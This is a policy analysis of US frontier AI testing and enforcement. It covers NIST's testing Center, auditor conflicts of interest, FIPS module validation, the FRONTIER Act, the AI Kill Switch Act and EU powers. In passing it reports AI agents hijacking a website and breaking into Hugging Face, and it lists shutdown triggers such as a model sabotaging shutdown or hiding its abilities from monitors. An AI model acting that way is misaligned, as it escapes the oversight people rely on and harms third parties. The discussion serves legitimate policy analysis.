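The main argument for keeping NIST out of enforcement is that companies will tell more to an agency that cannot punish them. Aviation has a precedent. In the 1970s the FAA wanted pilots and air traffic controllers to report their mistakes, but many were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before passing on what it learns, and the FAA waives some penalties for people who report promptly.

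The Center's record gives the argument some support. Anthropic volunteered unprotected models and documents on known weaknesses, and OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws the Center found in ChatGPT Agent. A company that expected a fine for each flaw would have its lawyers review everything before sharing it.

However, companies are not always open with a tester that cannot punish them. UK AISI cannot punish anyone either, and Anthropic still held back Mythos 5.1. OpenAI officials kept quiet for weeks about the German website their agents had hijacked. Companies seem to share more when they expect useful advice in return and less when the news is embarrassing.

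Supporters of a mandate can reply that the government would no longer need to rely on goodwill. A statute could require a developer to provide the model, documents and staff time, and penalize a refusal. That would work for anything an inspector knows to ask for, but less well for a worry that an engineer has not written down, or for advice on which tools bring out a model's best performance. A resentful company could also hand over a huge volume of documents on time without pointing out the few that matter.

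Congress could also give the tester the right to obtain information without the power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can subpoena records and witnesses after a crash, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. NIST could similarly test models and report its findings, while another office decided how to respond.

Companies would have less reason to be frank, because they would know that the findings were going to the other office. Removing names, as NASA does, would hardly help, because there are so few frontier developers that officials could often guess which one had the problem. Lower penalties for flaws that a company reports and fixes quickly would probably encourage more frankness.

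Separating testing from the decision to allow a model on the market also protects the test. In June 2026 several powerful people argued over whether Anthropic's models should return to the market. If the Center's scientists had made that decision, the same people would have had a reason to pressure them about the scores.

But an enforcer can ignore a separate tester, as officials seem to have done with the Center that month. The transportation board faces this problem too, and federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days. A testing law could include the same duty with a shorter deadline. Officials could still disagree with the Center, but they would have to explain why.

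### Proposals to move or enlarge the Center

Some legislators want to move the Center out of NIST, and a few have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department. Transformer's sources in the House Science Committee talks said that Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with careful safety testing. The Energy Department has national security resources, and the Departments of State and War have expertise in diplomacy and military uses of AI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require a study of smaller moves, either to another Commerce office or to a standalone agency within the department. The study would also cover whether the Center needs more money and authority.

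A move within Commerce would leave the Center under a secretary whose job is to promote business. Moving it to Energy or War would remove that conflict of interest but create others, since those departments want to use the models. Any move would also take up the time of a very small staff, some of whom might leave. The Center's biggest weakness in June was that nobody was legally required to listen to it, and moving it would not change that.

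The White House has meanwhile become more involved with the Center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information about a plan to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the Center. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, critics of the Center's informal reporting to the White House worried that the administration might alter or mute the Center's findings to please the industry, while others expected the Center to gain prominence and perhaps money.

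Both effects are plausible. Scientists who work near the president are more likely to reach him before he decides about a model, but outsiders will find it harder to believe that a favorable result was impartial.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo, proposes keeping the Center in Commerce and making it much larger. Under this plan, "CAISI+" would have:

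- separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research;
- a director who serves by law as the main adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and can call emergency meetings of the council's committees;
- 80 to 150 technical staff, hired under special pay rules;
- its own highly secure computers, cut off from outside networks, with less sensitive work going to the Energy Department's laboratories.

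The computers are the most distinctive part of the plan. A tester with full access to a model's weights needs somewhere to run the model. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for testing, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Protecting these chips from a foreign state trying to steal the weights would be harder and, according to the memo, would probably require new research. Without that protection, the Center could not safely hold the weights of the most capable models and would have to test them on the developer's premises or through an interface.

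The memo estimates a cost of $67 million to $155 million a year after setup. Its target for full operation was early 2027, assuming work began at once. It calls for the White House to study whether the Center needs legal powers, such as subpoenas or guaranteed access to models.

The plan would solve much of the clearance problem without moving the Center. It is less compatible with keeping the testers separate from decisions, because a director who advises the president in an emergency would be present when the president decided whether to restrict a model.

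### What NIST has learned from testing encryption

NIST already runs a system in which private laboratories do the testing. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that carries out a product's encryption, such as the chip that scrambles the data on a disk drive. Federal agencies that protect sensitive information with encryption generally have to use modules that the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with Canada's cyber agency, has checked against a standard called FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Modules In Process* sets out the steps:

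1. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the module and its documents.
2. The laboratory tests the module against detailed requirements and sends the government a report, with a signed letter recommending validation.
3. The laboratory pays NIST a fee in some cases. Government reviewers then study the report and send back comments, which the laboratory answers, sometimes after more testing.
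4. After a final review, the program issues a certificate number and publishes the validation.

NIST sets the rules and judges the evidence, but it does not enforce the rules. The program has force because agencies may not rely on a module without a certificate. The government is also not involved in the early stages, and according to NIST's *IUT List* (2026), the program has no detailed information about a module until the laboratory submits its report.

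The laboratories can expand when business grows, but the government's review staff cannot, and the program has had long queues for years. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reported in 2024 that only 19 modules had completed validation under the current standard, though the program had begun accepting them in 2022. NIST responded by issuing interim certificates. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explained that these lasted two years instead of five and gave less assurance, because reviewers had checked the modules less rigorously.

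The queue has since shortened. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2024) shows 238 modules in process in September 2024. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows 181 on November 30, 2026, about a quarter fewer. The public list gives the status of 172 of the 181.

| Who has to act next | Modules |
|---|---|
| Government reviewers | 101 |
| The laboratory | 65 |
| Both, for payment or the final check | 6 |

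Only 13 of the 101 were waiting for a review to begin. Nine had waited less than five weeks, and the other four, all from the chipmaker SK hynix, had waited since 2025. Another 69 were under review, the oldest since July 30. The remaining 19 had come back to the government with the laboratory's answers.

A NIST official told CyberScoop that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, despite staff losses. The publication also found that the 30 most recent validations had averaged 348 days, though that average probably includes modules that joined when the queue was longer. One Amazon module spent at least 377 days on the list before its final check, including 329 days waiting for a review that took 25, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

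Newer submissions may move faster. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reported that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module on May 19 and expected validation before the end of the year. By November 30 the laboratory had answered the government's comments and was waiting for a reply.

NIST is trying to automate some of the work. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratories would submit evidence in a structured form that software can check. Celi and colleagues acknowledge that reviews have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases.

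An AI testing law could likewise create plenty of private testing capacity and still leave companies waiting for the government. Six months is longer than OpenAI took to replace GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, so a model could be replaced while it was still in the queue. Lawmakers would also face the choice NIST faced in 2024, between holding products back and checking them less carefully. However, there are far fewer frontier models than encryption modules. The Center had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, while the encryption program had more than four times that number open at once.

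The standard would be much harder to copy. A laboratory can check an encryption algorithm's output against a known correct answer. There is no equally settled way to measure how capable a model is or to decide how much capability is too much. Accreditation shows that a laboratory follows a method correctly, which helps little if the method fails to detect dangerous capabilities.

A certificate also covers a particular version of a module, but developers change their AI models constantly. Finally, a mistake in an encryption report does not usually create a new weapon, but a laboratory testing an unprotected model would hold something that criminals and foreign governments want, so it would need far better security than an ordinary testing firm.

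### Which tests need a public body

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for patterns in nine other systems of inspection, covering products and services such as aircraft, medical software, company accounts and nuclear plants' computer security. They found that governments tend to do more of the work themselves under four conditions:

- an accident could seriously harm outsiders;
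- nobody understands the risk well;
- checking a company's claims is expensive;
- the inspector has to see sensitive information.

Governments also did more where a few companies dominated the market. Aviation officials take a large part in designing the audit and in gathering and judging the evidence. For radio devices, private bodies gather and judge the evidence, and officials supervise those bodies.

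Advanced AI meets most of these conditions, but some parts of an audit meet them more fully than others. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that involve examining a model's internals or retraining it. Private auditors could check a company's management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. If the number of models grew, public bodies would have to leave more of the work to private auditors.

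The study describes who does the inspecting in each industry but not how well they do it, and it states that it did not measure accident rates. The FAA misunderstood the flight-control software on the 737 MAX despite its heavy involvement in aviation. The recommendation still makes sense for AI, because the government has to develop tests and judge other people's, and its staff can hardly learn to do either without testing models themselves.

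*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private auditors should have a larger role because most governments cannot recruit enough specialists or adapt quickly enough, and because spreading the work among several auditors would keep any single institution from controlling AI oversight. Under its proposal, governments would still set and enforce the rules, as they do for company accounts.

The Center and UK AISI have both found faults that well-funded developers had missed, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. But neither has shown that it could examine every important model and significant update, as well as how companies use models internally. The Center could reasonably run the deepest tests of dangerous abilities, with help from cleared specialists, and repeat a sample of the private auditors' work. The auditors could do the more routine checking of how companies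 manage risk.

### Who picks and pays the private auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would retain its own independent verification organization as an auditor. The auditor would have an incentive to be lenient, because a harsh report could lose it a client. The problem would be worse than in most industries because there are so few clients. An auditor with three clients could lose a third of its income by offending one.

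The auditing of company accounts, the usual model for private auditing, is only partly reassuring. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect accounting firms and by limiting the other services they can sell to companies they audit.

Lawmakers could use several remedies for AI auditors, and most of them would work better together than alone.

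| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ban fees that depend on the result | Direct payment for a good report | The auditor still wants the client to hire it again |
| Have the government assign the auditor | Shopping for a lenient one | There may be few qualified firms to choose from |
| Pay auditors from a common fund | Threats by one developer to withhold payment | Someone has to set and collect the fees |
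| Rotate auditors and restrict job moves | Relationships that become too comfortable | New auditors have to learn the company's systems |
| Have the government repeat some tests | Careless or dishonest reports | The government needs its own skilled testers |

The Federation of American Scientists has also published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally. The best evidence for doing this comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013 and cited by Stein and colleagues. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and those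 factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assignment alone would achieve. The researchers could also check an auditor's report by measuring the chimney's emissions again. An official who doubted an AI auditor's report would find it harder to check, particularly if the developer had changed the model since.

### What Illinois and California have done

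Illinois has the strongest audit requirement of any state frontier AI law. From 2028, SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. As Charnock and colleagues quote the law, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing a safety framework that explains how the company uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore complete the audit without testing any models, and a company could get a clean report by following an undemanding framework.

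Starting with duties of this kind may make sense. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that named particular tests in 2026 might well require companies to run saturated tests by 2028. But in Illinois, the developer hires the auditor, so the law depends on auditors being willing to criticize their clients.

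California has focused on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presented it as a response to federal inaction in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating verification organizations and procedures for suspending them.

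The agency has to consider applicants' technical skill and conflicts of interest. An organization may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The organization must report each year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies before drawing up the rules, so the industry will have a say in who may audit it.

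SB 813 does not require any developer to hire one of these organizations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, it treats an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a company cannot win simply by producing a clean report. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

Neither state has results yet, so their laws are better evidence of what legislators will accept than of what works. The laws fit together fairly well, because Illinois will create demand for audits at about the time California starts to designate people who might do them. Neither state assigns the auditor or pays for the audit from a common fund.

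A shortage of auditors may be the more immediate problem. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's earlier frontier law, concluded that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. The contributors' later jobs illustrate how small the field is. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to a California state office, and one of the advisers to OpenAI. Such moves are normal and need not be improper, but a rule barring everyone with ties to a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

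### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedding evaluators in a developer's offices avoids some of the trouble of moving secret material, because the model's weights can stay where they are. It also lets evaluators ask the developer's engineers about odd results in person. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signaled general support for the idea, according to Charnock and colleagues.

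This kind of access makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. They may come to share the outlook of the company staff they work with, or hope to work for the company later. They will also see trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and including cooling-off periods in their contracts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own inspectors at power plants, limits how long they can stay at one site.

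Charnock and colleagues would also set the terms before the work starts. The developer would have to give a reason for refusing any information. It could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavorable conclusions, and the evaluators would tell readers if a deletion mattered. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. They would take serious findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and to the government if nobody in the company dealt with them.

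These are sensible protections against a company that wants to suppress a finding, but so far they are only recommendations. A developer that invites evaluators can end the arrangement unless a contract or a law prevents it. Going to the government last would be too slow in an emergency. A board that took ten days to respond to OpenAI's alert of June 27 would have used up most of the time before the break-in at Hugging Face.

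This work should go to a public body under Stein and colleagues' criteria, because the information is very sensitive and outsiders have almost no other way to check the company's claims. Yet the evaluators in both trials came from private groups. Putting federal officials permanently inside AI companies would alarm people who already worry about political misuse, and the Center has few staff to spare. Congress could instead require the largest developers to host private evaluators chosen by the Center, and give those evaluators the right to report an escape or a break-in to the government on the day they find it.

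## What the government could do after a bad result

If the Center found that an unreleased American model could break into well-defended networks, it could tell the developer, warn other agencies or publish the result, but it could not make the developer change anything. The Commerce Department could restrict exports of the model, as it did with Anthropic's in June, though no law ties that power to a test result. The bills before Congress would give officials more power, up to shutting down a system that customers already use.

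### From publicity to shutdown

The table puts the possible powers in rough order of strength. Some proposals contain several of them, so the table gives the clearest examples.

| Power | Proposal | Who decides | What they have to show | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the finding | FRONTIER Act | The auditor, whose report the developer must publish | The auditor's professional judgment | Remove trade secrets and security details, with reasons |
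| Demand more information | FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Another assessment is necessary | General administrative law |
| Order a correction | American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | The findings of its review | Not yet clear |
| Fine | AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A violation of the Act | A hearing before the fine |
| Seek a court order | FRONTIER Act | A federal judge, at the request of the Attorney General or a state counterpart | A violation of the assessment duties | Defend the case and appeal |
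| Block a release | Senate draft | Still under discussion | The model is unsafe | Federal court |
| Suspend a running system | FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A hearing in the department, then federal court |
| Suspend a running system | AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident has occurred | Petition the department, or go to a federal appeals court |

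The House text of the FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to post a summary and a redacted copy of its auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and to describe what it had removed and why. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought the company had removed too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding, check a fix or follow up on an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security subpoena documents and question people under oath.

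The FRONTIER Act is weakest on problems that pose no imminent danger. After a regular assessment, the developer has 14 days to tell the auditor what it has done or plans to do about the recommended corrections. The auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the Under Secretary receives that judgment within 30 days of the original report. This procedure doesn't let the Under Secretary order the corrections, so a developer that met every deadline but fixed very little could probably carry on until the danger became imminent. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might help, but that phrase appears among rules for auditors.

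A corrective order, a binding instruction to fix a specified problem, would suit most bad test results better than a suspension. OpenAI fixed the flaws the Center found in ChatGPT Agent within a business day. An order would matter only if a company refused to make such fixes. Until Trahan publishes the text of her revised bill, developers cannot know who would issue any corrective orders under it, on what evidence, or whether they would have to comply during an appeal.

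A developer that broke the assessment rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Attorney General could sue for the penalty and for an injunction ordering the developer to comply. States that had signed up to receive the reports could also sue, although the bill as introduced would displace their own laws on the subject. A federal case would take priority over a state's, so an Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could use this rule to delay the state's case.

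Under the U.S. Senate text of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, anyone who violates its requirements would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A judge could not set a lower fine for a trivial breach.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. This power would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a licensed auditor. An order could stop all work on the model, or prohibit only its use by certain customers or without a particular safeguard. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to modified copies, including fine-tuned versions with a new name, and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

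An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act on other evidence, such as a test by the Center. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgment. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip both steps if the danger is too imminent, but has to explain that decision in writing. If the developer received such an order on March 1, the latest dates would be as follows.

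| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The order takes effect |
| March 11 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| April 10 | Last day for the Secretary to rule, if the developer asked on March 11 |
| April 15 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 expires unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day would get a ruling by March 31, and the provisional order would expire by April 7 unless it became final. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than the government would need to win an ordinary civil case. The Secretary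 can also choose the hearing officer, so the department would be reviewing its own decision.

A final order needs a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift one within 14 days.

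The developer could ask a judge to review the evidence only after a final order. The case would go to the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge considers whether the Secretary reasoned properly from the evidence, without deciding the question afresh. A developer might therefore lose even after showing that a test result was quite uncertain.

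If the Secretary let a provisional order expire without making it final, the developer would never get that review. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but a developer that only thought the evidence was poor could not challenge the order in court. The Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without defending the decision before a judge, though not twice on the same facts.

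The legal standard is also broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which requires only the risk, not the catastrophe itself, to be close. Read literally, the definition might cover a model that could already help someone make a biological weapon, even if officials knew of nobody trying to make one. A court might read it more narrowly, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add very little.

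The power covers only catastrophes above the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* complained that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve no harm. Developers would probably have to report another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but to stop the evaluation behind it, officials would have to argue that the agents might go on to do far more damage than they did in July.

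A company that disobeyed an emergency order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General could get a court order to enforce an emergency order without proving, as is usually required, that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, deals with systems that have already caused trouble. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, said the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", as quoted in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the whole system down. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to act after any of these incidents:

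- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

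Because the bill leaves out incidents during structured testing, a bad test result could not by itself justify an order. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since a company that could lose its product by finding a problem would have less reason to look for one. But it also means that if the Center saw a model hide its abilities from a monitor during an evaluation, Homeland Security could not use the bill to shut the model down until it did the same thing outside testing, such as in a customer's copy.

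The harm threshold is far lower than in the FRONTIER Act, and three of the four triggers do not require any harm. The Secretary's response must be proportionate to the incident. For a minor incident, that might mean suspending some accounts or slowing the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

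A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its being issued. The bill doesn't state how strong the Secretary's evidence must be, require the court to expedite the case or set an expiry date for orders.

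The short deadlines resemble those in aviation law. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to request a review of whether the emergency is real, and gets an answer within five days. That request goes to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, whereas Lieu's bill sends the request back to the Secretary who made the decision. Congress could fix this fairly easily by naming a different reviewer.

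A shutdown would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that it could disrupt businesses that depend on the system. If a hospital used the model to sort urgent messages, an abrupt shutdown might be more dangerous than the fault that prompted it. The bill requires Homeland Security to consider such disruption when it writes the rules, including whether companies should be able to switch customers to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version would help only if it didn't have the same fault.

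### The Senate's duty of care

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model before its release. WLRN describes it as a revision of a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Reuters reported the terms in September, citing unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published the bill's text.

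The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

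A duty of care would make bad test results matter even when officials did nothing. If a company released a model after government testers had shown it a working attack, the company would struggle to argue later that it had taken proper care. The duty would also cover problems that no official had thought to prohibit. It would be vague, though, so a developer might not learn what counted as enough care until a court decided a case.

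The court's role depends on whether a block would stay in force during the case and who would bear the burden of proof, which the report didn't settle. If the block stayed in force, a company could win and still lose months of sales. If it were lifted, the model might be on sale, or its weights online, before the judge ruled. The burden of proof would matter just as much, because ten attempts at a test are often too few to show which side of a limit a model is on.

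### How much a daily fine would hurt

A company with a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $65 billion takes in about $178 million a day. The table compares the proposed maximum fines with that daily revenue.

| Maximum fine | When it applies | Share of the day's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | Breaking the FRONTIER Act's assessment rules | 0.6% |
| $2 million a day | Breaking the AI Kill Switch Act's general rules | 1.1% |
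| $10 million a day | Disobeying a FRONTIER Act emergency order | 5.6% |
| $20 million a day | Disobeying an AI Kill Switch Act emergency order | 11.2% |

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what it would gain by breaking the rule. If disobeying is worth *g* dollars a day, and the company expects to pay a daily fine *F* with probability *q*, the fine alone is enough only when

*q* × *F* > *g*

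A fine can usually exceed what a company would save by skipping paperwork. Even a $20 million audit would cost less than three weeks of fines at $1 million a day. Deterring a company from ignoring a shutdown order is much harder. Suppose the suspended model brings in $89 million a day, half the company's revenue, and costs half that to run. Disobeying would be worth about $45 million a day, more than twice the largest proposed fine, so it would be profitable even if the company were certain to pay.

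That sum leaves out several things. Many AI companies spend most of what they earn, so a fine of 11% of revenue could exceed the whole company's profit. The fines in the FRONTIER Act apply to each violation, and one decision might break several rules. A company that ignored a shutdown order and then caused a disaster would also face lawsuits, and it could lose customers or government contracts well before that. If a judge ordered the company to comply and it still refused, it would be in contempt of court, and the judge could keep raising the penalty. An executive deciding whether to obey a FRONTIER Act order would probably care more about the possibility of ten years in prison than about the $10 million.

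A smaller company that only just met the AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue test, and earned nothing else, would take in about $1.4 million a day, so even the $2 million fine would exceed its daily revenue. Homeland Security would have to consider the seriousness of the violation, the company's efforts to comply and whether it had reported itself. It would not have to consider the company's size, but could do so under a catch-all clause about what "justice may require".

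### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has much of what these bills propose. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to supply documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or to the source code. No American agency has this direct power to test a private model.

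The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with the law, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can also ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one. Before making any of these requests, it may open a dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding.

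The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores one of these requests. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a developer with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

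For a company with $65 billion in turnover the previous year, the European maximum of 3% is $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. A fine of $20 million a day would take 98 days to reach that total, and one of $2 million a day would take more than two and a half years. The European maximum rises with a company's turnover, which suits an industry where revenue can multiply within a year. A daily fine puts more pressure on a company to stop quickly, since the company could already have earned enough from the violation to cover the European maximum.

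These powers were only four months old in early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission had formally used any of them against a developer. Four months would be a short time for a case to end in a fine. The European system is therefore a useful example of a design that a legislature has passed, but it doesn't yet show whether a regulator would be willing to withdraw a popular American model, or whether the developer would comply.

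### Why enforcement might need to be public

Auditors cannot make a client fix the problems they find. Under the FRONTIER Act, customers and victims could put little pressure on the auditors. A licensed auditor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. Anyone suing would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

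Immunity might encourage more firms to do this work, and the bill replaces the threat of a lawsuit with the threat of losing a license. The Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's license if the models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems in writing. The threat works only if the Under Secretary is willing to revoke licenses, so the system still depends on government enforcement.

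Lawsuits normally come after the damage and can take years. Company policy is faster, but the people applying it have a stake in the result. An official might have made the same mistake as the OpenAI staff who let the hacking evaluation continue in June, but would not have had a product to release or investors to satisfy.

The government also has information that a single company lacks. It can compare incidents at several developers, and it knows from intelligence work whether a hostile group is looking for a particular ability. If two companies reported the same strange behavior, an official who saw both reports could order a check at a third, which neither company could do.

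Officials can act only if they hear about the problem. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. An engineer who knew that their company had misled its auditor would be a better source of information than most tests.

### Due process, trade secrets and political abuse

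The objections to public enforcement are strongest when officials can act before they have to justify the action. Some emergencies require that, because a model might copy itself or its weights might leak while lawyers prepare for a hearing. But forty-five days without judicial review is a long time in an industry where a company can replace its best model in a few months. Congress could let a court review a provisional order within a week, in private if necessary, and leave the order in force until the judge ruled. Officials could then still act quickly, but they would have much less opportunity to impose a suspension that no court could review.

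Industry would probably contest any new power in court. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" could invite legal challenges, Broadband Breakfast reported. An order that targeted one dangerous function would be easier to defend than one that shut down a whole product, so officials have good reason to use the narrower options in both bills.

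Trade secrets are easier to protect. Both House bills exempt sensitive material from public records laws, and the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary remove secrets from published orders if the order describes what kind of material was removed and why. These protections make it harder for outsiders to check the government's reasoning. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but doesn't have to publish provisional orders. Four congressional committees would receive every order within three days, so Congress would know about a suspension, but the committees could do little about it quickly.

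Politics is the hardest problem. The president can dismiss both secretaries at will, and under the July bill the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary. The FRONTIER Act's main safeguard is that Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors emphasized this in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer could ask a court to stop any action that bypassed Section 8. Had this been law in June, officials might have had to give written reasons for restricting Anthropic's models.

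However, the clause applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. An administration could say it was restricting exports for foreign policy reasons, and the company would have to persuade a judge that this was a pretext. A company that gave in to pressure in a private phone call would have no evidence to give a judge unless it was willing to describe the call.

Published test methods would be another check on favoritism, because officials would have to use the same methods on every developer's model, whether or not they liked the developer. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before a final order, but only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". A Secretary who never published any could skip the assessment. Congress could close that loophole by requiring NIST to publish the methods, except for classified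 details, and the Secretary to use them. NIST would still have no power over developers, but a Secretary who wanted to suspend a model would have to explain its result on a test designed outside the Secretary's office.

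## Money, staff and independence

The Center tests frontier models on about $10 million a year and has had no permanent director since July 2026. A testing mandate that relied on it would require more money and staff, and some protection for its findings. Any other tester Congress chose would have most of the same needs, because it would have to recruit the same scarce specialists.

### The Center's budget

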